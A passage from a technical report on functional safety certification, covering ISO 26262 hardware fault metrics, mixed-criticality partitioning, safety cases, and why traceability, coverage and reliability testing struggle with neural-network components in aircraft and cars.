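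ASIL D adds less to ASIL C than its reputation suggests. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists nine topics for coding and modelling guidelines, including low complexity and strong typing, and each topic has the same grade for ASIL C and ASIL D. In aviation, Level A likewise adds only two objectives to Level B. In both industries, most of the technical work starts at a lower level, and the top level adds more thorough testing and more independent checks.

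### Three numbers for hardware faults

The software methods address systematic failures. For random ones, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) requires developers to evaluate the hardware design numerically. They estimate a failure rate, λ, for each hardware part that bears on the safety goal, and assume that it stays constant over time. The usual unit is the FIT, which is one failure per billion hours. Developers then sort the faults of each part by their effect:

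- A safe fault does not significantly raise the chance of violating the safety goal.
- A single-point fault violates the goal directly, in a part that no safety mechanism covers.
- A residual fault also violates the goal directly. A safety mechanism covers the part, but misses this fault.
- A latent fault does no harm by itself, and neither the car nor the driver notices it. The danger comes when a second fault occurs. A dead backup sensor is one example.

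The percentage of a part's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls is its diagnostic coverage. From the sorted rates, developers calculate two ratios, adding up λ over all the safety-related hardware:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ single-point + λ residual) ÷ λ total

Latent fault metric = 1 − λ latent ÷ (λ total − λ single-point − λ residual)

*ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, an engineer's guide, compares the single-point metric with the "safe failure fraction" in IEC 61508. The single-point metric also gives credit for faults that cause harm only in combination with another fault, which is probably why ISO 26262 needs a separate metric for latent faults.

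The third number is a rate. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average probability per hour, over the operating life of the system, that random hardware faults will violate the safety goal. Infineon, a chip maker, describes it as one of two methods that Part 5 allows for this purpose. The other examines each possible cause of a violation individually. The targets are:

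| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| PMHF, per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

ASIL A has no targets, and some of those for B and C are only recommendations.

### A worked example

Take a steering controller with a total failure rate of 500 FIT. The figures are made up, but the method is the real one.

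| Part | All faults (FIT) | Could violate the goal if undetected (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage | Residual (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 200 | 100 | 99%, from a second core that repeats every calculation | 1.0 |
| Memory | 150 | 100 | 99%, from error-detecting codes | 1.0 |
| Power supply and inputs | 100 | 60 | 97%, from voltage and range checks | 1.8 |
| Protective circuits | 50 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
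| Total | 500 | 260 | | 3.8 |

Every part that could violate the goal has a safety mechanism, so there are no single-point faults. A fault in the protective circuits can do harm only in combination with another fault. A self-test at start-up finds 80% of the faults in these circuits, which leaves 10 FIT latent. The mechanisms trigger a warning whenever they catch a fault in the other parts, so those faults are not latent.

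The two ratios are then:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − 3.8 ÷ 500 = 99.2%

Latent fault metric = 1 − 10 ÷ (500 − 3.8) = 98.0%

For the PMHF, the residual faults contribute 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. To this the engineers must add the case in which a protective circuit fails unnoticed and one of the faults it should have caught then occurs. The mechanisms normally catch 260 − 3.8 = 256.2 FIT. Assume pessimistically that any latent fault disables all of them. The chance that one is present grows steadily over the car's life, here 10,000 hours of driving, so on average it is half its final value:

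½ × (256.2 × 10⁻⁹) × (10 × 10⁻⁹) × 10,000 ≈ 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The total is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁹, well below 10⁻⁸. The double-fault term is tiny because it multiplies two small rates, and nearly all the risk comes from the faults that the mechanisms miss. A real system has many more combinations of faults. Engineers often handle them with a fault tree, which starts from the violation of the safety goal and works down to the component faults that could cause it. The *In Compliance* article "Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics" works through an automotive case.

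The controller passes all three tests, but small changes would make it fail:

- If the voltage and range checks caught only 90% of faults, the residual rate would rise to 8 FIT. The PMHF would still be acceptable at about 8 × 10⁻⁹, but the single-point metric would fall to 98.4%, below the target.
- If every part failed three times as often, both ratios would stay exactly the same. The residual rate, however, would reach 11.4 FIT, and the PMHF would be too high.

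The ratios therefore measure the architecture, and better components cannot make up for a missing safety mechanism. The PMHF measures the actual risk across the whole item, so the steering system's sensors, motors and wiring have to share the 6.2 FIT that remains after the controller is counted.

Not all guides calculate the latent fault metric the same way. Systems Synapse, an engineering blog, leaves safe faults out of the denominator, which would give this controller 96.8%. Safety mechanisms also introduce risks. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, a conference presentation, separates the passive part of a mechanism, whose faults matter only in combination with others, from the active part, whose faults may violate a safety goal directly. For instance, a circuit that corrects memory errors could wrongly change good data. The example does not account for such faults.

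A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is ten times the aviation figure for catastrophic failure conditions, and there are far more cars than airliners. If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year with a PMHF right at the limit, about four of them would violate the safety goal every year through random hardware faults. Not every violation would cause a crash, since the fault might occur in a car park. But a popular car at the ASIL D limit would still fall well short of aviation's aim of no catastrophic failure in the life of the fleet.

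None of these figures is evidence that the software is correct. If a programmer swapped left and right in the steering controller, the failure rates would not change, and the single-point fault metric would still be 99.2%. The second processor core would not catch the mistake, because it runs the same program. Likewise, a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when the hardware works perfectly. When a chip maker advertises that a processor meets the ASIL D hardware metrics, the claim covers how well the processor copes with physical faults, not the quality of any model a buyer later runs on it.

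### Sharing a chip with less critical software

Modern cars often run several programs on one computer, and developing all of them to ASIL D would be expensive. ISO 26262 allows elements with different ASILs, or with none, to coexist if the developers show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in one element can cause another to violate a safety requirement. Without that evidence, the less critical element must also meet the higher ASIL.

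Software can interfere with other software in three main ways. One program can overwrite another's memory, use up processor time that the other needs, or send it messages late, corrupted or not at all. Typical defences are hardware that blocks access to memory outside a program's own area, a scheduler that reserves time for the critical program, and checksums and counters on messages. Developers must then analyse whether these defences are sufficient. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference Control of Mixed ASIL Criticalities* considers a chip in which a channel with no ASIL operates beside critical ones, and describes the analysis as resource-intensive because it covers every part of the design.

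Decomposition requires independence, which is a stricter condition than freedom from interference. According to exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, two elements are independent only if neither a cascading failure nor a common cause can lead to a violation of a safety goal. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of two controllers in one compartment of a car, both of which fail when water gets in. Neither controller made the other fail, so freedom from interference holds, but they are not independent because the water caused both failures.

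Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, wondered whether the wording of the standard's definition of freedom from interference was quite what its committee intended. Read literally, the definition covers only harm that begins with a failure. It would exclude a music player that does its own job flawlessly but overwrites the steering program's memory, which most engineers would also call interference.

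Partitions of this kind let a neural network with no ASIL run on the same chip as an ASIL D braking program without interfering with it, but they do not make the network's output trustworthy. The braking program can still rely on a false report of an empty road that arrives on time and with a valid checksum.

### The safety case and its reviewers

The developers write a safety case, an argument that the item achieves functional safety, supported by the documents from each stage of development. For the steering system, they would trace the safety goal down to tests and calculations and explain why these are enough. ISO 26262 requires each manufacturer to write such an argument, while DO-178C leaves its own implicit.

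Three kinds of "confirmation measure" then test the result:

- In a confirmation review, a reviewer judges whether a particular document, such as the hazard analysis, provides sufficient and convincing evidence for its purpose.
- In a functional safety audit, an auditor examines whether the team followed the processes it was supposed to follow.
- In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the item as a whole achieves functional safety. 42how, an automotive engineering website, notes that the assessor should consider the results of the reviews and audits.

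The required independence rises with the ASIL. At ASIL B, the standard recommends that someone other than the person who did the work carry out the audit and the assessment. At ASIL C, the assessor must be outside the team and report to a different immediate superior. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may still work for the same company.

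If engineers decompose an ASIL D requirement into two lower ones, the confirmation measures stay at ASIL D and the targets for random hardware failures do not change. Managers consider the results of the confirmation measures when they decide whether to release the item for production.

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defined a confirmation review as a check that a document met the standard's requirements. The 2018 definition refers instead to convincing evidence that the document contributes to functional safety, which leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

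### How this differs from Level A

A Level A developer has a fixed list of 71 objectives and may negotiate with the authority over how to meet them. An ASIL D developer also has fixed requirements, but can meet many of them by choosing among listed methods. MC/DC, for example, is an objective at Level A, so a developer who wants to omit it needs the authority to accept a substitute. At ASIL D, it is one of several alternatives marked "++", and a developer who prefers another combination must write a rationale that satisfies the assessor.

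ISO 26262 even allows a manufacturer to depart from a requirement altogether, if it can justify the departure and the justification passes an evaluation under Part 2. In aviation, the FAA or EASA would have to agree. With ISO 26262, the manufacturer chooses the assessor, and no public authority has to accept the safety case before the car goes on sale. (Some countries do require approval of a new vehicle type, and their authorities examine electronic steering and braking under separate regulations.)

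This flexibility makes it easier to introduce new kinds of evidence. A carmaker that wants to replace a coverage criterion with tests on a carefully designed dataset can propose this in its safety case, without waiting for a regulator to revise its guidance. But it also makes an ASIL D claim harder for outsiders to interpret. Two manufacturers can reach ASIL D with different methods and rationales, and safety cases are normally confidential, so a buyer or a court may have to rely on the assessor's judgment.

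### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, but the 2018 edition remains current. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot, running into early January 2027, on drafts that include Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes.

UL, a safety consultancy, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, extend the annex on software configuration to cover it, and add guidelines on handling training data. UL did not expect publication before 2027, which now looks right. The forecast dates from the start of the revision, almost three years ago, and the committee may have changed its plans for the content since.

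The scope of the draft Part 8 keeps a sentence from the 2018 edition that excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well the electronics perform when nothing in them is faulty. If a camera system misses a cyclist in low sun while all its hardware and code work as specified, the problem is one of nominal performance. Carmakers have to use other documents for such problems, chiefly ISO 21448 and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). If the sentence remains after the ballot, a learned component could meet the third edition's requirements on malfunctions and still detect objects too poorly for safe driving.

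## Which of these demands fail when behaviour is learned from data?

A neural network can satisfy much of DO-178C and ISO 26262 without special treatment. It fails at a few specific points in the chain of evidence, which a hypothetical example can help identify.

Suppose an airliner has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that finds the runway during the approach. For each image, the network outputs the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners. Conventional software uses these to calculate the aircraft's height and sideways position, and the autopilot steers by the result. If nothing else on board checks the network, a wrong output near the ground could destroy the aircraft, so the network is Level A.

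The network consists of layers of "neurons". Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It runs the network on many thousands of pictures in which people have marked the corners, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When the results are good enough, the engineers freeze the weights so that they don't change in flight.

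### What still works

The aircraft carries the inference code, which does the arithmetic and may be quite short, and a file of perhaps several million weights. If a given computer does the arithmetic in a fixed order, the same picture produces the same corners every time.

Engineers can write requirements for the inference code, review it, trace it and test it, as they would any other avionics program. Its timing is easier to establish than the timing of much conventional software, because a network of this type does the same number of multiplications for every image. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, likewise treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

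In a sense, the network has low-level requirements, because a programmer could write the code from a document listing every operation and weight. Traceability holds from that document down to the object code, but fails one level higher, between the requirement to find the runway and the description of a network that is supposed to meet it.

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint working group on AI in 2019, and on 30 April 2021 it published a review of existing standards, the Statement of Concerns. SAE International issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, and EUROCAE issued it as *ER-022*. According to Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the review concluded that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues put the conclusion more mildly, saying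 that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The milder version fits the runway network better, because much of the old evidence still works.

Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, a talk by leaders of the group, sorted the difficulties under specification, data, robustness and explainability. The 2025 presentation reduces the gap to three contrasts:

- Conventional engineers work from requirements and models, whereas machine learning works from data.
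- People design conventional software for other people to understand and audit. They cannot directly understand the design of a trained model.
- Conventional source code traces to functional requirements. The detailed design that comes out of training does not.

### What is a runway, in pixels?

The high-level requirement for the network is not especially hard to write. It might require each reported corner to lie within five pixels of its true position whenever the runway is in view. Testers can check this by using survey measurements of the runway and a precise record of the aircraft's position to calculate where each corner should appear. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, similarly accept that a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete, although it is abstract.

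Refining it is the difficult part. For the ground spoilers, designers could restate "on the runway" in terms of the software's inputs, as two compressed landing-gear legs or fast-spinning wheels. The runway network's inputs are pixels. A designer might start by describing a runway as a pale four-sided area whose long edges converge, but wet tarmac at dusk is dark, snow can hide the edges, and a taxiway also fits the description. Each exception needs another rule, and nobody can tell when the list of rules is complete.

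Salay and Czarnecki (2018) work through the same problem for pedestrians in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair. A height limit of eight feet excludes very few people but does not rule out dogs or dustbins. The rules also use words such as "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

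They recommend writing the strongest partial specification possible. For the runway network, one rule is that if the whole picture shifts ten pixels to the right, the reported corners must shift by the same amount. Another is that the corners must be consistent with the runway's known length and width. Such rules cover an unlimited number of pictures, which no set of examples can do, and engineers can use them in training, in testing and in flight. However, a network could obey both rules and still mark a parallel taxiway of similar size instead of the runway.

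Salay and Czarnecki also propose that, before training begins, developers check whether they can completely specify a safety requirement and implement it in conventional code. If they can, they should write the code. Developers therefore usually choose machine learning because they lack a complete specification, and more careful documentation would not provide one. Sometimes, though, engineers train a small network to reproduce a slow calculation that they already understand, and the original calculation is then a complete specification.

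### From a requirement to a weight

A reviewer cannot trace a single weight, say one with the value −0.0312, to a specific requirement, because the weight affects the result for nearly every picture, always in combination with millions of others.

The problem with the weights is that a single weight has no meaning of its own and an engineer has nothing to compare it with. Conventional avionics programs also contain data as well as code, such as tables of airspeed corrections, but an engineer can compare each entry in those tables with a flight-test measurement.

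Without these traces, developers cannot use tracing to find unrequested behaviour or unimplemented requirements, such as handling runways whose landing threshold is set back from the end of the tarmac.

Developers also lose a way to limit the effects of a change. When a requirement for ordinary software changes, the traces show which code to alter and which tests to repeat. If developers retrain the runway network with 500 extra pictures of snow, every weight may change. Salay and colleagues call this instability and note that training can give a different result even on the same data. Developers may therefore struggle to reuse any part of an earlier safety assessment, and they may have to repeat most of the verification after correcting one known error.

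### When the data become the requirements

The labelled pictures supply the missing detail about what a runway looks like, so in practice they serve as the low-level requirements. Salay and Czarnecki argue that they are a poor substitute. A training set is finite, and nothing guarantees that it represents the conditions in which the network will operate. It may contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare, and the world may change after the data is collected. Training does not count as verification either, since it only fits the network to the same examples.

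Using the dataset as the requirement is also circular. A reviewer can reject a written requirement by comparing it with what the aircraft needs, but has no independent basis for calling the dataset wrong if it is itself the requirement, even if half the labels put the corners in the wrong place.

Developers can deal with this by writing requirements for the data. They start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component should work, such as the airports, the minimum visibility and the permitted angles of approach. They then specify how many pictures they need of each condition and how accurate the labels must be. Reviewers can check the dataset against these requirements much as they would check code. But someone has to think of the conditions first. A team that lists rain, snow and low sun may not think of the black rubber that tyres leave on the touchdown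 zone, and checking the data against the list would not reveal the omission.

Known errors cause a further conflict. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer fixes it. A trained network nearly always gets some of its test pictures wrong, and its developers normally accept this if the number is small. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failure on a known input as serious, at every ASIL. The standard's allowance for a low failure rate covers only random hardware faults. (Whether developers can show a low enough error rate on new pictures is a statistical question.)

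### One picture, full coverage

A single test can give a network 100% structural coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, because the inference code is simple. It consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, all of which run for every picture. The main decision in the code is whether a neuron's total is negative. A single picture produces millions of totals, some positive and some negative, so it exercises both outcomes. The decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more. Except for any error-handling code, even a photograph with no runway in it would give the runway network the coverage that Level A requires.

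The measurement shows that the inference code has no unused parts, but it gives no information about the weights, which determine whether the network can distinguish a runway from a road.

Researchers therefore looked for a measure that applied to the network itself. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Neuron coverage distinguished between test sets far better than code coverage did. Even a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so testers seemed to have room to improve.

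Later results were discouraging:

- *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports finding further misbehaviour after coverage was complete. The contrast with the figures for handwritten digits suggests that the score depends heavily on the network and the threshold.
- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has its main finding in its title.
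- *D-Score* (2023) summarises experiments in which raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

The experiments described in *D-Score* are the most damaging to the case for neuron coverage, because they suggest that aiming for high coverage can make a test set worse. Presumably the easiest way to activate a rarely used neuron is with an image that no camera would produce.

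Finer versions have the same basic weakness. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another adapts MC/DC by treating neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next as the decision. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measures this and five other metrics on several networks, including TaxiNet, which uses camera pictures to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centreline as it taxis. In the spoiler software, though, each condition was something an engineer had written down, such as "the left leg is compressed". A neuron's sign need not correspond to anything in the requirements, so a tester cannot tell from a missing combination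 which requirement to look at.

### What has replaced neuron coverage

A leading successor, Neural Coverage (NLC), dates from 2023. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests, and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found that it lacks properties that any coverage measure needs. Suppose two tests give one neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs +5 and −5, gives:

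(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) ÷ 4 = 62.5

The score has fallen although the tester has only added tests. NLC's developers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs the ±5 tests first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5 and stays there. If the ±10 tests come first, it stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so the tester can't tell when to stop.

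Other approaches have moved away from counting individual neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys several that follow paths through multiple layers. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, combine neuron coverage with four other families of measures in one tool:

| Approach | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Surprise adequacy | How far the network's internal activity on the test pictures differs from its activity on the training pictures |
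| Input distribution coverage | How many combinations of features the test pictures include |
| Boundary coverage | How thoroughly the tests explore inputs on which the network is close to changing its answer |
| Mutation score | The share of deliberately damaged copies of the network that the tests can tell apart from the original |

Input distribution coverage is the closest to what an aviation authority might want, because it concerns the pictures and not the network's internals. If ten features each take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, complete combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values to cover (45 pairs of features with 25 combinations each). Kim and colleagues report that the measure correlates strongly with finding faults. However, the features come from a second neural network, trained to summarise pictures, so they may not match conditions an engineer would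 recognise, such as rain or low sun. The assessor would also need a reason to trust that second network.

None of these measures can yet replace structural coverage in DO-178C, where engineers trace each gap to a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code. They are also awkward to use. Kao and colleagues cite recent interviews in which industrial practitioners complained of inconsistent workflows and techniques with no publicly available implementation.

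### Unintended functions and small changes

Suppose a network is trained to find runways, and every runway in its training pictures has grass on both sides. It may have learned to find a grey strip between two green ones. It would then pass tests at similar airports but fail at one in a desert, or mistake a motorway through fields for a runway. In conventional software, a reviewer might notice a rule about grass, or a coverage tool might flag code that no requirement explained. Neither method works on the network, because any rule about grass is spread across its weights.

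Salay and Czarnecki regard passing a test for the wrong reason as a form of unintended function, and would require developers to analyse why each test passed or failed. Some tools can highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer, which might show that it relied on the grass, but they explain only one picture at a time. Salay and Czarnecki add that an explanation is useful as safety evidence only if it describes what the network really did, and some methods produce plausible justifications instead.

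Small changes to the input cause a different kind of trouble. Imagine a neuron connected to a million pixels, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Change the brightness of every pixel by 0.004, about one step on a 256-level scale and far too little to see. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the neuron's total moves by roughly 0.04. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up:

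1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 40

The effect is a thousand times larger for a picture that looks the same. Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness, and testing with random noise is very unlikely to expose it.

Ordinary software can also react sharply to a small change, as one extra knot of wheel speed may raise the spoilers, but an engineer chose that speed, and testers can try values on either side of it. They can also assume that if the program works at 80 and 120 knots, it works at 100, because the code treats the whole range alike. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, point out that it is unclear how to divide a deep network's inputs into groups that can be treated alike. A correct answer for one picture of a runway is therefore weaker evidence about similar pictures than testers are used to. For some networks, mathematical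 verification can rule out harmful changes within a small distance of a given picture.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers with software that nobody developed to avionics standards. The aircraft runs a translated version on a smaller processor, and the two can give slightly different answers:

- The aircraft may store numbers with fewer digits.
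- It may add them in a different order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.
- Its processor may round at different points, for example by combining a multiplication and an addition into one step.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, define four levels at which the versions can match. They can share only the mathematics, or also the number format, or also the order of every operation. At the strictest level, even the use of the hardware matches and the answers are identical to the last bit. Exact replication is costly, so they propose a margin instead. Suppose the runway corners may be wrong by at most five pixels, and the trained network's worst error on the test pictures is three. The version on the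 aircraft may then differ from the trained one by up to two pixels:

error on the aircraft ≤ error of the trained network + difference between the versions ≤ 3 + 2 = 5

The implementation team only has to compare the two versions. It doesn't need to know where the corners really are.

Valot and colleagues tried this on two helicopter networks, one estimating the aircraft's weight and the other the loads on it. For the weight estimator, the tightest margin was 0.008. On an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was 0.0000007, more than ten thousand times smaller. On an Intel server, a standard 16-bit format also passed, as did 16-bit and 14-bit integers, while 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed. (For the loads network they also fail 14-bit integers, although the difference they print, 0.01, is smaller than the margin of 0.015.)

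The comparison used only test inputs, about 4,300 for the weight estimator, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof covering all inputs to future work. They rebuilt the weight estimator by hand because no code generator they considered could handle its layers. ONNX, the common file format they used for exchanging models, does not define what happens when a number is too large for its numeric format.

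Large image networks may need a hardware accelerator, which does many multiplications at once. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes work on one that stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, a coarser format than any Valot and colleagues tested. Image networks often tolerate 8-bit numbers well, so the format may still be usable, but developers would have to check the 8-bit version specifically. The accelerator's original compiler made so many transformations that engineers could hardly trace its output back to the network. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a replacement that works in separate steps and saves the result of each for inspection. So far they have used it to run a small image network in simulation.

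This work repairs the lower part of the chain. If the trained network mistakes taxiways for runways, a faithful translation will do the same.

### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Salay and colleagues (2017) tried to measure the damage on the automotive side. They went through the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, 34 of which apply to individual software units, and sorted those 34 into three groups:

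- Some carry over unchanged, such as testing boundary values and injecting faults.
- Some need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which reviewers read the design together.
- About 40% do not apply, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

Henriksson and colleagues note that 27 of the 34 methods are highly recommended at ASIL D, and that seven of those 27 need adapting: semi-formal notation, inspection, semi-formal verification, static code analysis, comparison of the model with the code, branch coverage and MC/DC. The two safety experts they asked about the seven thought current tools could already handle both coverage measures, but Henriksson and colleagues call a network's branch coverage irrelevant and its sensitivity to disturbances more important. As the cow example also suggests, the coverage target is easy to meet because it reveals so little.

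The 40% figure makes the loss look both larger and smaller than it is. Many of the inapplicable techniques are coding rules, and programmers can still follow them when they write the inference code. On the other hand, a simple count gives a rule about variable names the same importance as a review of the whole design. Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report covers verification and testing separately, and gives highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. The share that remains usable, averaged over the four ASILs, is:

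| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

The runway network has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable design. The report gives no figure for that combination, but the figure can't exceed the lower number in each column, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain. These scores are old and depend on judgements about each method, but they show that the loss is greater for verification than for testing. People can still test a network they don't understand, but most of the other checks involve reading it.

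### Matters of principle and engineering gaps

A runway cannot, even in principle, be completely described in pixels. This problem comes from the task, so it would also affect a hand-written program for finding runways. Reviewers could trace every line of that program to a rule and still not know whether the rules were right. A finite set of pictures also cannot, even in principle, establish how the network will behave on all other pictures. Statistics can at best put an upper bound on how often it will be wrong.

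Traceability and coverage fail as written, because no one will ever trace a single weight to a requirement or learn much from the coverage of a few loops. But both were meant to find missing and unwanted behaviour, and other evidence might also do that. Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO 26262 should state the intent of each technique instead of its details, which would make substitutes easier to judge. In aviation, the applicant would have to work out the intent first, because DO-178C seldom states it.

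Differences between the trained and installed versions are an engineering gap, and work on semantics preservation has closed much of it for small networks. Data management is also mostly an engineering gap. Sensitivity to small changes is only partly one, because engineers can reduce it and sometimes prove limits on it, but only for the kinds of change they have thought to describe.

The demand concerning unintended function is the hardest to classify. It may be possible to learn to read a network well enough to find a rule about grass, and conventional reviews also miss things, as Qantas Flight 72 showed. But those reviewers could read the design, and after the accident investigators could identify the exact 1.2-second period that caused it. If the runway network steered an aircraft towards a motorway, investigators could replay the picture and reproduce the error, but they might still be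 unable to say which other pictures would cause it.

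## Can testing show that a learned component fails rarely enough?

Testers can count a neural network's mistakes without understanding how it works. If they could show through long testing in realistic conditions that it almost never failed, the missing traceability and uninformative coverage scores would matter much less. But a catastrophic failure condition must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating a rate that low takes an enormous amount of testing.

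### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If testers see no failures, they can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Testers need about 3,000 failure-free hours to support a rate of one failure per thousand hours, and about 3 billion, or some 340,000 years for a single unit, to support one failure per billion hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3 ÷ λ to about 4.7 ÷ λ hours, where λ is the target failure rate per hour.

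Many units can share the work:

| Failure-free operation | Total hours | Rate it supports at 95% confidence, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A flight-test programme | 3,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 airliners for one year (3,000 hours each) | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| The same airliners for 30 years | 90 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A million cars for one year (400 hours each) | 400 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The same cars for seven and a half years | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

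The airliners would need a thousand years to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The cars could support a claim of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the ASIL D limit for random hardware faults, in nine months. Car fleets therefore provide far more data than aircraft fleets, but only after the manufacturer has put the cars on the road. The hours also count only if the component does not change during them and somebody notices every failure.

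Even a long service record leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. With one event like Qantas Flight 72 in 28 million flight hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is nearly five times the observed rate.

### Why debugging does not get there faster

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this arithmetic and found none. They set a target of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

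One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model. Programmers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

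Faster testing helps only some systems. If a component handles one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target would take 16 days of testing. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so each hour of flight contains at least 36,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs, but concluded that nobody could test whether the programs failed independently at such low rates.

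Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed beforehand with what a test reveals. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

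After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running a million. An observer can be confident that it will run a million hours without failing only if they were already confident of this before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini also explain why debugging improves reliability less and less as it goes on. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove those and are left with the rare ones. In the data they analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They cite evidence that in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new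 fault, and only another long run can give confidence that it has not. Retraining a network is worse in this respect because it may change every weight.

Later readers often took the 1993 paper to mean that testing can never support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to make very long simulated tests feasible. A million processors, each simulating flight at ten times real speed, would get through 3 billion hours in under two weeks. But the result would depend on the simulator. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator would have to include every condition that upsets the component more often than about once in a billion hours, and developers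 could check that only by having seen those conditions in reality.

### From hours to images

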